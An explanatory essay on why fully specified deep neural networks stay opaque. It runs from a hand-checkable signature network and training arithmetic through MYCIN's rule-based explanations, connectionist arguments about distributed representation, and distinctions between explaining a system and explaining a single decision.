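# The black-box problem in deep learning: whether understanding a model's mathematics explains its decisions, and what this means for trust

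## How a network can be fully written down and still be a black box

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, into an output, such as a diagnosis, by doing a very large amount of simple arithmetic. People often call such a network a black box, meaning that they can see its inputs and outputs but don't understand how it gets from one to the other. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number in it and, in principle, repeat every step by hand. But this usually doesn't tell them why the network gave the output it did, and experts in the mathematics often understand this no better than anyone else. That matters most when somebody has to act on the output, like a doctor who must decide whether to operate.

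### Weights and training

The basic part of a network is a unit, or neuron, which only loosely resembles a brain cell. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, adds the results and a stored constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The function is usually max(0, z), which turns a negative sum z into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Here, "weights" means both the stored multipliers and the constants, though specialists call the constants "biases".

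Engineers arrange the units in layers, each feeding the next, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* in the textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), explains that they are "hidden" because the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but give no target for the layers before it. The training algorithm therefore has to determine what those layers do.

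People choose the arrangement of units, but training sets the weights. It usually starts from small random numbers. A computer runs the network on examples with known answers and scores the errors with a formula, the loss, which is large when the outputs are far from the answers. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

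new weight = old weight − step size × slope

These steps then repeat, often millions of times. This is gradient descent, and backpropagation calculates all the slopes efficiently.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose an office wants to flag any form that carries exactly one of two required signatures. Let x1 be 1 if the first signature is there and 0 if it is missing, and let x2 do the same for the second. A network with two hidden units can do the job:

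h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The office flags the form when the output exceeds 0.5. There are only four possible forms.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | No |

The signature example is new, but its numbers come from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, which uses them to solve a standard exercise called "exclusive or". The chapter also shows why the network needs hidden units. Without them, the output could only be a weighted sum of x1 and x2. But adding the second signature must raise the output when the first is missing and lower it when the first is present, and one fixed multiplier on x2 cannot do both. The best weighted sum outputs 0.5 for every form, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

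Counting zeros, the network contains nine weights: four 1s leading into the hidden units, the constants 0 and −1, the output multipliers 1 and −2, and a final constant of 0. No single weight represents the rule "exactly one". Neither hidden unit does either, since h1 counts the signatures and h2 counts the signatures beyond the first. The rule describes what the nine numbers compute together.

With two inputs, a reader can still recover it easily by running the four cases and noticing the pattern, or by using algebra. With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are 2^30 cases, just over a billion, and a person checking one per second would need 34 years. A computer would get through them quickly, but somebody would still have to notice the pattern in a table with that many rows. With 60 inputs, a computer checking a million cases per second would need more than 36,000 years. A small colour photograph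 has thousands of inputs, and each can take many more than two values.

The same network can show what training does. Suppose the multiplier on h2 starts at −1 instead of −2, and everything else stays fixed for simplicity. A form with both signatures now gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the office flags it, and the network in effect follows the rule "at least one signature". If the loss is the average squared error over the four forms, it is 1/4, and its slope with respect to this multiplier is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier moves to −1.25 and the output for the doubly signed form drops to 0.75. The next two steps bring the output to about 0.56 and then 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the office no longer flags the form. The network's rule has changed from "at least one" to "exactly one". The training procedure made this change only by adjusting the multiplier to reduce the error,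 and nobody wrote down either rule.

Real training adjusts all the weights at once, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that it would usually not find a solution this clean. It could instead end at h1 = max(0, 0.37·x1 + 0.37·x2), h2 = max(0, 1.9·x1 + 1.9·x2 − 1.9) and output = 2.70·h1 − 1.05·h2. Apart from rounding, this network gives the same four outputs as the clean one. Infinitely many other networks do too, and most have weights that look random.

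### What "understanding the mathematics" can mean

Understanding the mathematics of a network can mean knowing its architecture and training procedure, having all its weights, or having a theory of why training works. A person can do any of these without the others.

A network's architecture and training procedure are the easy part to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who take a course on the subject understand those lines. But neither the students nor their teachers can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the difficulty of compressing what the network has learned. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe,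 although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found such a short list for the board game Go, or for recognising objects, because so much of the relevant knowledge consists of particulars. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle. A short program can extract many such details from the training data, but a description of them would still be long.

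Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls networks "fully transparent" mathematically, since anyone with access can inspect all the weights and compute with them. The difficulty he identifies is that, in general, nobody can restate a network's formula in terms of the thing it is about, such as skin or tumours, in a way that shows how its parts contribute to an output.

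Since November 2026, there has been evidence that a language model can get information from a list of weights that means nothing to a person. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a small game-playing network, with no tools, and asked which game the network had learned. The model correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence. But Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, notes that the prompt had labelled the network's inputs (moving objects, obstacles and so on), which is a substantial hint.

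Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the unlabelled weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network. Claude's arithmetic was good. It correctly worked out from stored statistics that one network had stopped after about three training updates. It also noticed that another network's outputs fell into two groups, which were the vehicles and animals of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but every class pair it named was wrong because it had relied on CIFAR-10's usual class order. It also mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on photographs of animals. These were mostly single runs of one model, so the error rates mean little, but the result of the renumbering test is hard to dismiss.

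A much larger test points the same way. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems on small networks and allowed it to write analysis programs and run a network up to 50 times. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determine the answer, such as finding the largest output a network can produce. It solved only 65 of the 126 reading tasks whose answers depended on how a network treats real data that Astra had not seen. Newer models did markedly better on a sample of the hardest problems, so that figure will probably soon be surpassed. The gap still makes sense, because the weights fully determine the network's mathematical function, but how that function relates to real data also depends on the data, which the weights file does not contain. Even correctly identifying the task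 a network performs falls far short of explaining why it made a particular decision.

Nobody has a complete theory of why training works. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that the field still finds most of its methods by trial and error, though they think a theory is emerging. They list what goes into a trained network: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss to be lowered) and the learning rule. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity. Some parts of a theory already work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of scaling laws, which predict a network's final loss from its size, data and computing budget before it is trained. The same essay notes that no theory can reliably predict when a network will cope with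 unfamiliar inputs.

If the theory does arrive, it will greatly help engineers, but it will not obviously help the person whose form the office has flagged. Simon and colleagues expect it to deal mainly in coarse aggregate statistics, much as physics describes a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a compact description could work for brains, because each brain cell may be unique, whereas the atoms of a gas are interchangeable. They also think that brains, like trained networks, store a mass of detail about the world that cannot be compressed. Even if such a description does work for networks, correctly predicting that a network will err on 3% of cases would not explain its output in any one case.

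### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot understand it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps its system to itself. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code. The third is the nature of the method, because mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions at once does not match the way people reason and give things meaning.

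The signature office could be opaque in any of these ways. If it refuses to release its nine numbers, a court order would fix that. If the applicant doesn't understand the expression max(0, z), a teacher could explain it in ten minutes. But if the network has 30 inputs and a few thousand untidy weights, an applicant with the full file and a doctorate in mathematics might still not know why the form was a problem. The black-box problem in deep learning is this last kind of opacity, which remains after both disclosure and education.

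### The question as medicine posed it

*What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017), a paper about medicine, argues that even when people understand the mathematical principles of these models, the models "lack an explicit declarative knowledge representation" and so have difficulty producing explanations. A declarative representation stores knowledge as separate statements or rules that a person can read, check and change one at a time. The office manual has one if it contains the sentence "flag any form with exactly one signature", while the network that does the same job has nine numbers. The question is whether this difference is what stops people who understand the mathematics from explaining a network's decisions.

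The black-box problem was raised in medicine for several reasons. Some early AI programs applied logic to symbols that people could read, and could print a trace of their steps, so researchers knew what they were giving up. Doctors also combine very different kinds of evidence (the paper deals with images, molecular data and text), and any of these might have influenced a result. Holzinger and colleagues also expected that software would sometimes overrule the doctor, and argued that the doctor must then be able to retrace the machine's decision on demand. They thought the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was to take effect in May 2018, would make black boxes difficult to use in business, though they did not read it as a duty to explain everything all the time.

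Often people can't reliably check the answer either. In a companion article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Katharina Holzinger, Mak and colleagues compare finding weapons in photographs, where a person can easily check a single result, with detecting cancer, where no human check comes close to 100% precision. Their medical example is a 2017 network that classified skin lesions about as well as 21 board-certified dermatologists, after training on about 1.3 million general images and then nearly 130,000 clinical ones. When a dermatologist disagrees with a system that good, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, so knowing the reasons on both sides would help. The article therefore proposes replacing the question "Can we trust the results?" with "Can we explain how and why a result was achieved?"

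The dermatologist may not have reasons to offer, though. Holzinger and colleagues concede that people tend to assume human experts can explain their decisions, but that experts often cannot or would rather not.

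## The argument that networks hold no explicit statements of what they know

Holzinger and colleagues put their diagnosis into a single sentence with a "hence" in the middle. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A deep neural network has no explicit declarative representation of what it has learned.
2. Explanations come from declarative representations.
3. So a network has difficulty producing explanations, even when people understand its mathematics.

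The sentence doesn't state the middle step, but the "hence" depends on it. The step could mean that readable rules are enough for an explanation, or that no explanation is possible without them. The conclusion follows only if rules are necessary, or nearly so. Holzinger and colleagues support it with the example of the early programs that could print their steps, which suggests that rules help but can't show that nothing else would.

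Their own paper lists linear regression among the methods that are interpretable by design. This is awkward for the argument, because a linear regression is only a weighted sum, made of the same kind of numbers as a network. People can read it because each number belongs to one named input, so a doctor can say "each extra year of age adds 0.3 to the risk score" and check whether that is sensible. If this counts as declarative, the argument depends on whether each part of a system means something on its own, not on whether anyone wrote the parts as sentences, and it is more plausible in that form.

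Goebel, Chander, Holzinger and colleagues later made a stronger version of the argument in a workshop paper, *Explainable AI* (2018). They argue that people need explicit models to explain a result. They add that AlphaGo and DeepStack, programs that beat top players at Go and poker, have no internal model of their task. But in the same sentence they describe the programs' representations as defying human interpretation, and a representation that nobody can interpret may still be a model of the game.

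### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

We can test whether rules are enough by looking at a program that had them. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a laboratory dye test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. Each conclusion has a number for the strength of the evidence, which is 0.8 in this rule.

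MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could settle the identity, then turned each unsettled condition in those rules into a new goal. It asked the doctor for any facts it needed about the patient. It also kept a history tree, which listed every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and the condition that failed when a rule did not apply.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, revised from a 1977 paper, shows how the program used this record. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. The program went one step up the history tree, found Rule 037, which it was working on, and printed it in English. It listed the conditions it had already established: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or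 without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there would be evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the family *Enterobacteriaceae*. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program moved up another level to Rule 003, which used the family to help identify the organism.

The HOW command went down the tree instead. When the doctor asked how the program had established the point about oxygen, it displayed Rule 027 and the strength of the evidence. When the doctor asked about the Gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

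MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In another example, a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found only Rule 033, which requires a round organism. This one was rod-shaped.

The program did not need to understand medicine to do this. Its rules used about 60 standard building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate a rule by filling in blanks. Scott and colleagues say that printing the rules is enough as long as they adequately show why the program took an action.

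MYCIN had an advantage over a network because it drew its explanations from the rules and records that had produced its advice. The explanations therefore had high faithfulness, meaning that they matched what the program had computed. A doctor who disagreed could find the rule to object to. Still, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) report in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* that nobody ever used MYCIN in clinical routine, perhaps because it was a stand-alone program and its rules took so much work to maintain.

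### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, tried to use its rules for teaching. If the rules contained what experts knew, a tutoring program should have been able to teach it to medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982; published in a journal in 1983) describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student.

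Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print this rule but couldn't explain it, because nobody had entered the reason. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the same article, gives the missing steps. The drug binds in growing bones, which permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want that.

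Clancey points out that experts who know the reason for a rule can break it in unusual cases. Suppose only tetracycline could treat a child's deadly infection. A doctor who knew that the danger was stained teeth would give the drug, but one who knew only the rule could not tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

Other knowledge was hidden in the arrangement of MYCIN's rules. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic, because its authors assumed that children aren't alcoholics. That assumption was only implicit in the order of the two conditions. When several rules could settle the same question, the program tried them in numerical order, which depended on when each had been entered. No rule stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. So even a program made of readable statements left a good deal unstated,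 and it differs from networks in degree.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey's explanation is that experts don't need to go through the intermediate steps behind a rule, because those steps stay the same from patient to patient.

A justification also has no natural stopping point. The one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, which is why nobody asks why black teeth are bad. But a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still works well as a memory aid.

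Clancey later became more sceptical about the distinction between explicit and implicit knowledge. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he asks why stating separately that children are rarely alcoholics would make MYCIN's knowledge more explicit, given that the program doesn't understand what alcoholism is. On this view, whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it.

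A defender of the 2017 argument could reply that Clancey asked for too much. In their 2019 paper, Holzinger and colleagues distinguish the explanations physicians give each other from those teachers give students, and they mean the first kind. Perhaps a working doctor needs only the trace, though there is a little evidence against this.

### XPLAIN and the missing reasons

In the spring of 1979, William Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. They asked questions aloud and Swartout answered them. One user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could describe its method in English but had no record of medical reasons like this one.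 *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) does not formally analyse the sessions, so they show only that medically trained users ask for justifications, not how often.

Swartout compares such a program to a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for, and a program can give good advice without containing the reasons for its steps. Its designers worked through those reasons when they wrote it, but left them out because the program ran well without them.

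Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, which built the advisory program from medical facts and general methods that people had written down. One fact was that too much digitalis can make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, and another was that low potassium has the same effect. One method was to look for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug and lower the dose if it is present. XPLAIN recorded how it combined the facts and methods to build the advisor. When a user asked why the advisor lowered a dose for low potassium, XPLAIN could use this record to give the medical reason.

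Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program in this way, but XPLAIN still could not help a user who misunderstood its terms. During the trials, someone had wondered whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady. Answering that question requires some model of what the user thinks the word means.

Declarative rules can give an accurate account of the steps a program took, but they can't by themselves show that those steps were reasonable. XPLAIN did better by adding more explicit statements, which partly supports Holzinger and colleagues. But this worked only because people had reasons for their design choices and could write them down. Training a network produces no such reasons. An engineer could log every change to every weight and learn only that each change was meant to reduce the error on the training examples. Even if somebody managed to turn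 a trained network into a list of rules, those rules would lack justifications, as MYCIN's did.

### A network that stored sixteen sentences

The other half of the argument is that networks contain no separate statements. The most careful defence of this claim predates the deep learning boom and is about people. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain burning, turned out not to exist. They take no position on whether memory does work that way.

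Their argument starts from the ordinary assumption that each belief is a separate state, has a content that someone could put into words, and can cause things on its own. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler is lying when he claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would support the inference, but people assume there is a fact about which one he used. A doctor makes the same assumption when asking which of two suspicious findings led a program to its diagnosis.

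Ramsey and colleagues then built a network, Network A, and argued that such questions make no sense for it. The network had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. They coded each of 16 sentences as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the rest. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. Ten sentences were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right output for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

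"Dogs have fur" is hard to locate in this network. The code for that sentence switches on eight inputs, each of which feeds all four hidden units, so 32 of the 64 input weights contribute to the result. "Dogs have paws" also switches on eight inputs, six of them the same, so the two sentences share 24 of these weights, along with everything after the hidden units. Adjusting a shared weight to change the output for fur will usually shift the output for paws too. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role.

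If the argument about Network A is right, the problem is worse than Holzinger and colleagues suggested in 2017. They think the reasons for an output are difficult to extract, but with Network A there would be no fact about which stored item was the reason.

For comparison, they trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". A semantic network, an older kind of memory model, gives each proposition its own labelled node, so anyone could point to the addition. Networks A and B differed in many places, but none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence.

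This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained from different random weights on the same 16 sentences would probably also differ throughout, as the signature network's many solutions suggest. To isolate the effect of "Fish have eggs", the researchers would have needed a second network trained on the original 16. The overlap in the weights is better evidence, but some of that overlap comes from how the researchers encoded the sentences and from using only four hidden units to represent 16 sentences.

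They limit their thesis to networks whose storage is widely distributed and whose hidden units don't individually stand for anything, and they accept that other networks have units that represent particular features. The example proves that a network can store sentences without a separate part for each, but whether a large modern network does so has to be determined by examining that network.

### Hidden, temporary and tacit knowledge

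Several critics replied that the networks might still store the sentences separately, in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody looking at the memory could find it, yet someone who knew the system could erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought the critics had to show that such a code was likely. That was reasonable in 1990, but researchers have since reported locating and editing individual facts in much larger networks, so the question is now partly experimental.

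Critics also suggested that the network encodes a sentence in the activity of its hidden units rather than in its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answer that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it.

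That is a good objection if the question is what a belief is, but it matters much less for explaining a decision. A doctor who asks why a program flagged a patient wants to know what happened in that case, and a temporary pattern could be part of the answer, though somebody would still have to work out what the pattern stands for.

Critics also suggested that the knowledge is tacit. A dry sugar cube is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. Similarly, Network A could be said to know that dogs have fur because it would produce the right pattern if given that sentence. MYCIN's assumption about children and alcohol was tacit in much the same way, since it showed only in what the program did.

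Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but point out that the dispositions in their network can't operate separately. It makes no sense to say that the one about the hotel was active this time and the one about the train was not. This seems a sound objection to using tacit knowledge in explanations. If we say that a network tacitly knows something, we can predict its outputs, but we can't identify which piece of knowledge produced a particular output.

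### Smolensky's distributed knowledge

Ramsey and colleagues based much of their view of networks on Paul Smolensky's 1988 article *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*. In Smolensky's account, a network's weights encode its knowledge and do the job that a program does in an ordinary computer. But the network has no separate symbol for each item. A single hidden unit usually stands for nothing that has a name, and information about any one thing is spread over many units and weights. Smolensky called such systems subsymbolic.

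He also saw that when such a system fails because it has represented the world wrongly, it may be impossible to trace the failure to any one part. A doctor could correct a bad rule in MYCIN, but engineers can retrain a whole subsymbolic network and hope that the error goes away. Retraining may disturb something else.

Smolensky compared networks and symbolic models to quantum and classical mechanics. Quantum mechanics is deeper and more accurate, but classical mechanics still gives good answers over a wide range. If the comparison holds, a statement such as "this network flags forms with exactly one signature" can be a good approximate description of a network that stores no such rule. Ramsey and colleagues preferred a comparison with caloric, the fluid once believed to be heat, because physicists abandoned that idea altogether. They admit that there is no general test for whether an older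 theory should be kept as an approximation or abandoned, and that deciding requires judgement.

Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues, by analogy with physics, that the absence of belief-like parts from a network would not show that there are no beliefs. Quantum theory contains nothing that looks like a table, yet nobody infers that there are no tables. Bogdan objects to an earlier step, the assumption that everyday talk about beliefs is a theory of how the mind is built. He argues that it is a social practice for sharing information about one another.

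Bogdan's point bears on whether explanation requires stored statements. People explained each other's actions by beliefs and wishes for thousands of years without knowing anything about how brains store them. These explanations are often wrong, but they are still explanations, and people can give them without first finding stored statements in the brain.

### Whether the parts of a network stand for anything

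Part of the difficulty is that "representation" has two meanings, which Duede (2023) distinguishes in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. In the sense common in neuroscience and AI, a pattern of activity is a representation if it has an identifiable effect on behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. Networks trivially have representations of this kind. Philosophers of science usually use a stricter sense, in which a model represents something by corresponding to it, as a scale model corresponds to a bridge.

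A network's inputs and outputs correspond to its subject matter because people decide what they stand for, for example that one input is height in centimetres and another is weight in kilograms. The correspondence is doubtful for everything in between. Duede places models on a scale. Linear regression is near one end, since nearly every term stands for something observable. The lattice gas, which simulates flowing liquids on a two-dimensional grid in discrete time steps, is near the other. It reproduces large-scale flow quite well, but anyone who studied its grid to learn what water consists of would be badly misled.

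Duede argues that researchers should, at most, treat deep networks like the lattice gas. The available evidence gives no general reason to think that individual units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of the world. He adds that they still might, because the networks are too opaque for anyone to confirm this or rule it out. A researcher who assumes that the parts are meaningful risks finding meanings that aren't there.

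This is probably the best version of the claim that networks lack declarative representations. It denies only that people have good grounds for reading a network's model of its subject part by part. The network could still have learned something, or even have such a model. Unlike the 2017 version, this one also specifies what evidence would count against it, namely reliable demonstrations that particular internal parts stand for particular things.

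### Solving for what a system believes

Even such a demonstration might not be enough to explain a decision. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that knowing which concepts are active inside a system doesn't show how they fit together. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. A lending program might represent that a certain group often fails to get loans because it has learned this as a fact or because it is trying to bring it about, and the difference would matter a great deal to an applicant.

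Chalmers therefore proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are relations to a proposition such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. Attitudes active at a given moment would be in the activity of the units, and lasting ones, which may be inactive, would be in the weights. Critics of Ramsey and colleagues had pointed to both the activity and the weights.

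None of this requires a system to store sentences or have a mind. Chalmers uses a notion of attitude broad enough to cover even a thermostat, which on this view represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Map-like representations also count, such as those a mouse has of the places it knows. So a system could lack a declarative representation in Holzinger's sense and still have contents that a person can state, though the statements would belong to the interpreter's account of the system.

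Someone with a full copy of a network faces a problem like one the philosopher David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis imagined trying to understand a man called Karl, starting with complete knowledge of Karl as a physical system and nothing else. From that, he had to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

Two sets of beliefs and goals might fit the same weights and behaviour equally well, and then the log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Chalmers is also describing a tool for researchers, which he distinguishes from explaining a diagnosis to a doctor or patient, who would need something less technical.

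Clouseau's inference would be a good test of a thought log, because a useful log would record whether he relied on the hotel or the train. If a network works like Network A, it contains no such fact to record, and better tools would not change that. Better tools could help if the network stores its knowledge more separately, since the fact would then be there to find.

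## Explaining how a system works and explaining one decision

The question about Clouseau concerns a single inference. Someone could know a great deal about how Clouseau reasons in general without knowing whether the hotel or the train gave the butler away. People who ask for an explanation of a network may likewise want to know how it works in general or why it made a particular decision, and it is easy to give them the wrong kind of explanation.

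Transparency of principles means knowing how a system works in general, including its design, training and method of calculation, while transparency of a particular decision means knowing why the system gave this output for this case. An applicant who knows that the signature office flags every form with exactly one signature understands the principle. To know why the office flagged her form, she also has to know which signature was missing. When people complain that experts understand a network's mathematics but can't explain its decisions, they mean that the experts have plenty of transparency of principles but very little transparency of decisions.

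### One distinction under several names

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions" in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They asked which kind European data protection law requires, a question that later reached the courts. In their example of credit scoring, a lender can describe the types of data it uses, the purpose of the score and its likely effect on interest rates before it scores anyone. It can tell an applicant her score, the data it considered in her case and how much each item counted only after it has scored her. They note, however, that if the lender fully discloses a simple linear model, she can work out the reasons for her result before she applies.

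Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish global interpretability, which covers a model's behaviour over all its inputs, from local interpretability, which covers one input or a small region around it. *Transparency of What?* uses the terms "model transparency" and "decision transparency", and adds transparency about a system's purpose and about its data.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, find the distinction broadly useful but think it fails when an argument relies on it. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, and the same model decides every applicant's case. So in many systems, a complete explanation of the model, together with an applicant's data, is enough to determine the decision.

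A complete explanation of a model would account for the calculation behind each decision, but "complete explanation" can mean two things. It can mean an explanation that a person fully understands, which nobody has for a large network, or the full list of weights, which determines the output without showing anyone why. Most explanations that people receive are incomplete, and these can easily be true of the system in general but misleading about one decision. A lender might truthfully report that postcodes have little influence on its scores on average, even though a postcode tipped the score of the person asking.

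### Creel's three levels

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some of them called a plan to let deep networks do the sorting "a nightmare", because they couldn't check why the networks had thrown a collision away. Creel uses this case in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* to argue that scientists need to say which part of a system they want to see. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

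In the signature office, functional transparency means knowing the rule that the network flags forms with exactly one signature, and structural transparency means knowing how the nine weights produce that rule. If the scanner misses a faint second signature, the network flags a properly signed form even though the rule and the weights are both correct. Only someone who looked at that run would find the mistake.

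A large trained network is transparent to a different degree at each level. Its functional transparency is incomplete because, as Creel notes, machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that trains the network and the one the network learns. Engineers understand the training algorithm but usually can't describe the learned one.

Structural transparency is hard to achieve even in ordinary software. Cosmologists working on a sky survey discovered coding errors only when they compared the results of two standard packages, one written in C and the other in Fortran. Engineers can at least map an ordinary program's components and what each does. A network has thousands of components or more, all tiny and simple. Engineers can trace how every unit in a smaller network responds to a photograph, but the trace doesn't show how much each unit contributed to the answer.

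Run transparency is the easiest kind to get for a network on an ordinary computer, since engineers can record the input and every intermediate value. It helps with faults such as the one Creel describes in balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the data. But even a perfect record of one run is a very long list of numbers that doesn't explain why the network made that decision.

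The three levels therefore don't correspond neatly to the distinction between principles and decisions. Creel illustrates this with LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to a complicated model's outputs near one case. For a patient diagnosed with flu, LIME might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as a kind of functional transparency, although it covers only one diagnosis. The original system may have weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors, and it never calculated LIME's sum. The list can still expose something odd the system has learned, such as treating toe injuries as a sign of short-sightedness, but it can't replace an understanding of the whole system. If it could, a program would count as transparent even when people could follow only the path that leads to an error message.

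### How much of a model a person can take in

John Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* defines terms for how much access a person has to a system's workings. A system is tractable if it consists entirely of steps that someone could compute, which is true of every technical system. It is intelligible if a trained expert can inspect it, though perhaps only a piece at a time. It is fathomable if a person can hold the whole model in mind at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

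| Type of system | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long rule lists; random forests, which combine many decision trees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deep networks; human beings | Yes | No | No |

Zerilli attributes the difference between the second and third rows mainly to linearity. In a linear model of any size, each input makes a separate contribution, so only the limits of human memory and attention make the model hard to understand. In a deep network, the inputs interact in so many ways that nobody can separate their effects. But linearity can't be the full explanation, because rule lists and random forests aren't linear either, and the signature network is non-linear but small enough for anyone to understand. The difficulty seems to come from non-linearity and size together.

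Tractability means understanding a network's mathematics and nothing more. It allows a formal explanation of the output, which is a correct calculation. Zerilli contrasts this with a semantic explanation, which would show what each part of the system contributes to the result.

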